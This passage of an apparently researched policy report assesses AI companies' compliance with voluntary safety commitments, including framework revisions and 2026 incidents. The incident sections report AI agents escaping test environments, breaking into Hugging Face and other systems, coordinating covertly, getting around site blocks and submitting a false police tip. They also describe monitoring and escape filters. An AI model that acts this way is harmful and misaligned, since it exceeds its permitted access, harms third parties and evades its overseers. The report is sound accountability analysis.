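3. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a 1 if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if they did not.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first seven companies, scored lowest with 13%.

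Companies scored lowest on the promise to guard model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

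A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which does not prove a breach. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly.

A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise if a company that kept the promise would have told the public. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws has good reason to advertise this, because people need to know about the program to send in reports, whereas one that monitors its staff for spies has reasons to keep quiet.

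Suppose, for example, that a company has a 50% chance of having a bounty programme and the same chance of having an insider-threat programme. Suppose also that 95% of companies with a bounty programme would advertise it, but only 30% of those with an insider-threat programme would mention it. If a company has published nothing about either, the chance that it has a bounty programme falls to about 5%, while the chance that it has an insider-threat programme falls only to about 41%. The low scores on outside reporting are therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise than the even lower scores on model weights.

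A score of 1 doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point on child protection for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company also got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to attract customers.

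Some scores are weak evidence of whether a company kept a promise, because the promise hardly applied to it. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, largely because companies without models that generate sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Conversely, some companies lost points for not describing how they guard model weights, although they mostly do not develop models.

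The threshold a model had to pass for the promises about particular models to apply also varied. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set it at the "current industry frontier" for the first seven companies, but at each company's own best model to date for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which in some cases may not have passed the threshold.

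The two scorers agreed on 76% of their initial scores, which is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering by coin flip would agree on about 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the promises themselves. If two researchers who have studied the text cannot agree on whether a company has "empowered" its safety team, the company is unlikely to know exactly what it promised.

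Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other companies 41%. The forum's members include the largest developers, which have more to report and more staff to report it, so the gap does not show that membership improves conduct. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within six months of making a promise, what they have done to keep it, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

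The scores are also almost two years old. They predate most of the models and safety frameworks that people argue about today.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is far easier to check, because it had a deadline, February 2025, and anyone can see whether the document exists. Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its running list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gave this picture in December 2025:

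| Published by December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 2: Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | 2: IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | 4: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 2: 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten months after the deadline, six of the original sixteen companies had not done what they promised. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. This shortfall is the clearest compliance failure on the public record.

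Mistral and Zhipu still build leading models, so their missing frameworks matter more than that of Inflection, which had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. So at least two of the missing frameworks had still not been published two years after Seoul.

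Mistral may have written a framework that the public has not seen. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to send a framework to the European Commission but not to publish it in full. An unpublished framework would protect the public to some extent, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one.

A framework first published in 2026 is weaker evidence of voluntary compliance than an earlier one, because California law now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks.

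Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have no published framework either. They did not sign at Seoul, so this is a coverage failure. But both were among 17 Chinese companies that pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not disclosed the results. Chinese law also requires a security assessment before a public launch, though Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether DeepSeek kept its pledge.

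### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, assesses the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. For each framework, it gives a score on every criterion, along with the supporting passages and a suggested improvement.

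Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| How the company reduces risks | 21% | 54% |
| How it looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
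| How it measures risks and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

Like the test that Kunkel's team built from food companies' own nutrition limits, the combined score makes it harder for companies to argue that a practice is impossible, because a competitor has already adopted it. Companies can still argue that standards from nuclear power are unfair to a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that banks and airlines have used for decades. Even the combined score is low on measuring risk, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of science.

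Stelling and colleagues' scores measure whether a company's framework contains certain commitments, not how well the company carries them out. Cohere could follow its framework fully and still score 8%, while a company with an excellent framework could ignore it. A company might also take precautions that it has not written down.

Even so, the study helps explain why breaches are hard to prove. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep that promise without pausing. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, and many describe their limits with words such as "severe" but give no way to measure them. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some companies had also weakened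 their frameworks between versions, which is a different problem from breaching them.

### Three disputed cases

Most accusations of broken promises concern a particular release or document. Three well-known ones show how much depends on the wording.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable AI models in the world, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Paying subscribers could use it at once and other users within days. Google published a short report in mid-April and a fuller one, with the results of tests for dangerous abilities, late that month. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

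Google had said in April that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report once the model was generally available. After the letter, it told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

The wording of Google's commitments does not support a finding of breach. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new public release, and at Seoul it promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments, but neither text set a deadline. Google did publish a report. The critics have a stronger argument about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk to those who use it. California has since required large developers to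 publish their report by the time they release a new frontier model.

On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI published a draft safety framework that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It said it would publish a revised version within three months. In May, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI gave no public explanation at the time. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, before publishing the final framework on 20 August.

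xAI clearly missed the deadline it had set itself, by more than three months. Whether it also missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft counts as a published framework. The Seoul text did not rule out drafts, and METR lists xAI among the companies that have published a framework. But the signatories had promised to explain how they would keep their models' risks within limits, and xAI's draft did little to explain this because it covered none of the company's existing models.

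In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's risk thresholds to its model release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is more serious than missing a deadline, because a company can still publish a late document, but publishing it achieves little if nothing in it affects a release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself acting contrary to its operators' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke both its own policy and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

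OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work on its own for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

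To reach a verdict, someone would have to decide which reading of the framework is correct and, if OpenAI's is, whether the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no direct test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. An outsider can form a view on the first question by reading the framework, but has to depend largely on OpenAI's results for the second.

This case has the highest stakes of the three because it concerns a safeguard on a capable model and a law with penalties. But the law does not resolve the ambiguity, since what counts as violating a company's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear", as Stelling and colleagues note. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it. If California's courts treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a strong reason to write them clearly. Without such a ruling, the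 company decides what its own wording means.

Only one of the three accusations is firmly established as a breach. xAI missed its own deadline for a document. The promises that might stop a dangerous release are vaguer.

### Newer scorecards and the promised audits

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group best known for its 2023 call to pause large AI experiments, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators, from safety testing to whistleblower protection. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, got failing grades.

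These grades are a poor measure of whether companies kept their word. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is only one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though none of these companies had promised to endorse it. The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

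The three studies measured different things about Anthropic. Wang and colleagues gave it 80%, based on how often it published evidence of doing what it had promised the White House. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, based on how much its own framework commits it to. The institute gave it a C+, based on how well experts think it handles risk overall. A company that keeps modest promises can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two, so a low grade from the institute is better evidence of insufficiency than of non-compliance.

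The institute says it cannot verify most of what the companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It sent all nine companies a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record, and five replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Outside scrutiny also depends on a few small organisations. SaferAI updated its ratings of the frameworks in July 2026, but the institute noted that AI Lab Watch, another tracker it had relied on, had not been updated since September 2025.

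All of these scorecards predate September's Joint Commitment. On 6 December 2026 Stan could report a timetable for its auditors and board committees, but no completed audit. A missing auditor should not count as a breach before the deadline at the end of December, nor should the timetable count as compliance.

The earlier studies provide part of a baseline for judging what the accord changes. Of the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined, seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's framework already included commitments to outside audits, while the institute was still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to introduce them. If all three companies have hired an auditor by January, each will have kept the same promise, but the accord is more likely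 to have made a difference at Google DeepMind and Meta than at Anthropic.

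## When does rewriting a promise count as failure?

A diluted promise is harder to judge than a broken one, because companies also have good reasons to revise their promises. For example, a framework written for the chatbots of 2023 is poorly suited to the agents of 2026. It is hard to tell whether a company revised its promise because it learned something or because the promise had become inconvenient.

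Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study. Anthropic has published nine versions of it since 2023, and anyone can compare them.

### The promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's if-then commitments included a promise to pause development and release if the safeguards for the next level of dangerous capability were not ready in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

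Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. This wider exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firm.

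### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft of model weights by states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
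| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must show how it has made the risks acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific goals, which are not binding |

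Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still requires the company to hold back in two situations. First, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic must match their precautions. Neither requirement covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation most people worry about.

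The policy also changed which rule is the default. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In that case it now follows the weaker rule, whereas the old policy kept the strict rule in force unless Anthropic knew enough about its competitors' safeguards to justify using the exception.

Later versions soften this a little. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, commits it to "strongly consider" doing so. But every company is free to pause, and the old promise mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to.

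### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has reason not to do so alone. Usually, a company that holds back alone loses something but still makes the public slightly safer. Anthropic went further, claiming that if it stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

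A lone pause makes the world safer only if it removes more danger than it adds. It removes the danger from the model the company would have built or released, but adds danger by letting less careful developers get ahead. Nobody can measure either danger, and a company with a business to protect has an incentive to think the added danger is large. A six-week pause gives up little of a lead, while pausing until security experts can defeat a foreign intelligence service might give up all of it. So the concern about less careful developers justifies dropping an open-ended promise to pause better than it justifies making no promise of a shorter one.

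Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post announcing the new version. It admitted that it had expected its thresholds to be much clearer than they were. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, but its own doubts made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also cited a finding by the think tank RAND that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said it chose not to.

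Williams and Freund report another reason. If crossing a threshold triggers severe consequences, a company has a motive to decide that its model has not crossed it. Milder consequences should produce more candid assessments.

### Abandoned or broken?

Critics say that Anthropic presented the pause as binding and then gave it up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the company was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments", and some critics reply that the old promise was stronger than that. The wording of version 2.2 supports them, since "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is explicit. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

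Even so, the public evidence shows that Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than broke it, using a power to amend that the policy had always contained. To break the promise, Anthropic would have had to train or release a model while the old policy was in force and forbade it, and nobody has shown that it did.

Anthropic cannot rewrite the Seoul promise to hold back a model that exceeds the company's risk thresholds, and that promise has no exception for careless competitors. If Anthropic went ahead with such a model on the grounds that others were doing worse, it could comply with its own policy and still, on a natural reading of the Seoul text, break its promise to governments.

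GovAI's verdict is mixed. Williams and Freund first reacted badly, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real, and admitting high risk in a published report will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reporting. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. They concluded that dropping the promise openly was better than pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and using its exception.

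Anthropic had some other choices. Williams and Freund themselves suggest undemanding promises that it could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before each release of a sufficiently capable model.

### OpenAI's version of the exception

OpenAI put a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

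OpenAI's exception is easier to monitor than Anthropic's arrangement. A competitor's release is public, and OpenAI has to announce its response, so outsiders would know if it had used the exception. The requirement stays in place until OpenAI does so. Under version 3.0, Anthropic does not need an exception, because the strict rule is no longer the default.

OpenAI's clause protects a company from being the only one to hold back, but its test of overall risk is a weakness. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little risk. Each company could truthfully conclude that adjusting its own safeguards made hardly any difference, and together they would settle just above the standard of the least careful developer.

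### Signs that separate learning from dilution

Four things help distinguish a legitimate revision from a failed commitment: when the company made the change, whether it published its reasons, whether the new commitment is as strong as the old one, and whether an outsider reviewed the change. None is decisive alone. Even a suspiciously timed change can be legitimate, since a company may notice a badly drawn threshold only when a model gets close to it.

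Anthropic does poorly on timing. On 10 February 2026, it announced on its policy page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, it removed that threshold and the duty to show that the resulting risks were acceptable. In its defence, Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which met part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

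Smaller changes follow the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The company said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard, the same month it first applied the safeguards at that level.

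The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed as well. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. If more computing power and better algorithms normally increase effective scale ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean an increase of about 81-fold. On 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off date for its August risk report, the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by the cut-off. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from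 the company's private figures, just short of double, and that most of the researchers concerned leaned toward "not yet".

But if the July change was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it did not work for long. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. This fits the company's claim that it would be more candid once candour had fewer drawbacks. The rewrite also gave up a security commitment. Anthropic used to require itself to protect model weights against theft by states at this threshold, and now it recommends that the industry do so.

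Anthropic does much better on published reasons. It explained the rewrite on the day it took effect, listed what had not worked, and keeps a log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened their frameworks without stating any justification. However, Williams and Freund found no explanation for Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear risks. A published reason also only lets outsiders check the argument, and here they can see that it rested on a forecast about competitors rather than on something that had happened.

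The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one but restrains Anthropic less, so it is not an equally strong replacement if the old promise was meant to restrain the company. The risk reports give the public new information, including about models that Anthropic uses only internally. The roadmap has also had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early. But publishing a report does not prevent Anthropic from going ahead with a model, and the company can revise the roadmap's goals.

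The policy also did not require any outsider to approve the change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders now examine the company's risks more closely than before, though the terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying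 it could help other developers.

On balance, the revision weakened the promise to hold back, but it did improve reporting. Good reasons make the weakening more forgivable, but the policy still requires less where it matters most.

### When competition is the reason

A company's reasons for weakening a promise can also be evidence about other companies' promises. If Anthropic was right that it could not safely stop alone, then it acted reasonably, and its reasoning implies that no leading developer can be relied on to keep a promise to stop while its competitors are free to continue. In that case, the remedy would be a rule that binds all leading developers, rather than blame or a fine for Anthropic.

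Now suppose Anthropic was wrong and pausing was feasible. Then it gave up a promise it could have kept, and nothing in the voluntary system prevented this. That calls for minimum requirements that companies cannot rewrite. The system looks weak in both cases, though for different reasons.

It is debatable how much weight this argument deserves, because it was a prediction and it was convenient for the company that made it. A record of a company dropping a particular safeguard because a competitor lacked it would be much stronger evidence. There is also some evidence against the argument. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 and its shares rose, so a short pause may hurt a company less than the argument assumes. However, OpenAI had written the same worry into its rules ten months before Anthropic's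 rewrite, which makes it harder to dismiss as one company's excuse.

Anthropic states in its own policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant developer. Williams and Freund thought in March that the company's lobbying did not go as far as this reasoning implied. In November its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would include compulsory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still believes in a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes others to match it, and says it works best when the careful company leads.

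If a law required all the leading developers to hold back dangerous models, Anthropic would lose its stated reason for not promising unconditionally to do so. Whether it then restored the promise would be good evidence of whether competition had been the real obstacle.

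## What do AI incidents reveal about self-governance?

Much of the evidence about AI companies' safety commitments comes from documents the companies wrote themselves. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. These incidents show how the companies' controls worked in practice, including how long companies took to notice a problem and what they did about it. Few of the incidents were clear breaches of a commitment, because hardly any commitments covered them.

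### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents behind the break-in were its own.

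OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Both were supposed to stay in a closed environment. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck searched other companies' computers for answers. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

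OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe two months of earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what was happening |
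| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the internal server they were using for messages | Took the server offline, closed the known holes and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | Continued the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Continued the tests |
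| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face, told the company and then the public |

Bad luck played some part, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, but a weak safeguard mattered more. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

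OpenAI also missed warnings, and it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes any missed alert look worse, and judging the 27 June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then, responders had found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server, and they had linked earlier activity on it to the agents. They patched the flaws they knew about, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

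According to OpenAI's account, a team saw something important in May, and leaders did not understand its significance in July. The account does not describe managers overruling staff who had raised an alarm. The company failed to pass on information, which can happen without anybody deciding to take a risk.

### Did the breach break a promise?

None of OpenAI's public promises clearly ruled out what happened. The Seoul promise applies when a model's risk crosses the company's own threshold, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that. The White House promise to guard unreleased model weights is more relevant, because the agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging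 Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). But OpenAI's account does not mention any theft of weights.

OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the model did not seem able to work alone for long. It could not reuse that defence for the July agents, which worked for days without human direction. But the breach does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework, because it happened during an internal test, not a release.

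European reporting rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The incident is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's commitments were insufficient than that it broke them, since it could have kept every promise and still lost control of its agents.

### What outsiders found

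After July, independent researchers began searching the public internet for other traces of OpenAI's agents. On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective, which works on AI safety, reported about 17,000 posts by the agents on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Within days, Fortune (2026) reported activity on a dozen more sites.

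The Nightingale Collective also found that agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI's employees learned only from this discovery that their own AI was responsible, two people told Reuters. The same story, published in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had been testing Hugging Face for weak points as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed a stolen login from that day, but researchers said the probing went further than its report described. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence connecting the probing to the July breach.

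OpenAI said that neither it nor its field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to regulators rather than the public, and thousands of posts on a dormant wiki do not fit any of the code's categories well. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" either. OpenAI's silence about the wiki therefore probably broke no promise or law.

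### The 19 published cases and the Medicare portal

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

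In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Doubts about whether this was ethical appeared more than once in the agent's written reasoning. The automated system that graded its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, so training could have encouraged more of it. In another case, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

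These incidents look more like the result of weak safeguards than bad luck, because the same pattern occurred across unrelated tasks. An agent with internet access met an obstacle and went around it. Some incidents may also count as cases of ignored warnings, since in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. That applies only to tasks where the agent was not supposed to be online, and some tasks allowed internet access.

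Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would share information about risks with governments, but that promise had no deadline. How bad the three-month delay looks depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it found out in September, its monitoring was poor but its reporting was prompt, whereas if it knew in June, it waited three months to tell a government that its system had been breached.

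### Anthropic's incidents

Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said that its models had also attacked real systems during tests. It had searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the connection was live. In one case, Claude attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic had not made sure that the environment was closed, so a weak safeguard is the most likely explanation. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

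Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched its recent tests for escapes, but such a search might miss a model that had permission to use the internet and misused it.

On 9 October Anthropic reported several such problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but police called the two-month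 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The October report shows that Anthropic's first account of the summer was incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* had already made the same point about both companies. The report is not clear evidence of a broken promise, because none of the collective pledges specified how quickly Anthropic had to inform a website's owner. It also cannot show that later fixes failed, because the event happened in July.

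### What staff know and whether they can say it

Employees could provide some of the best evidence about self-governance, because they see models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, promises that the company will not tolerate retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied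 that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

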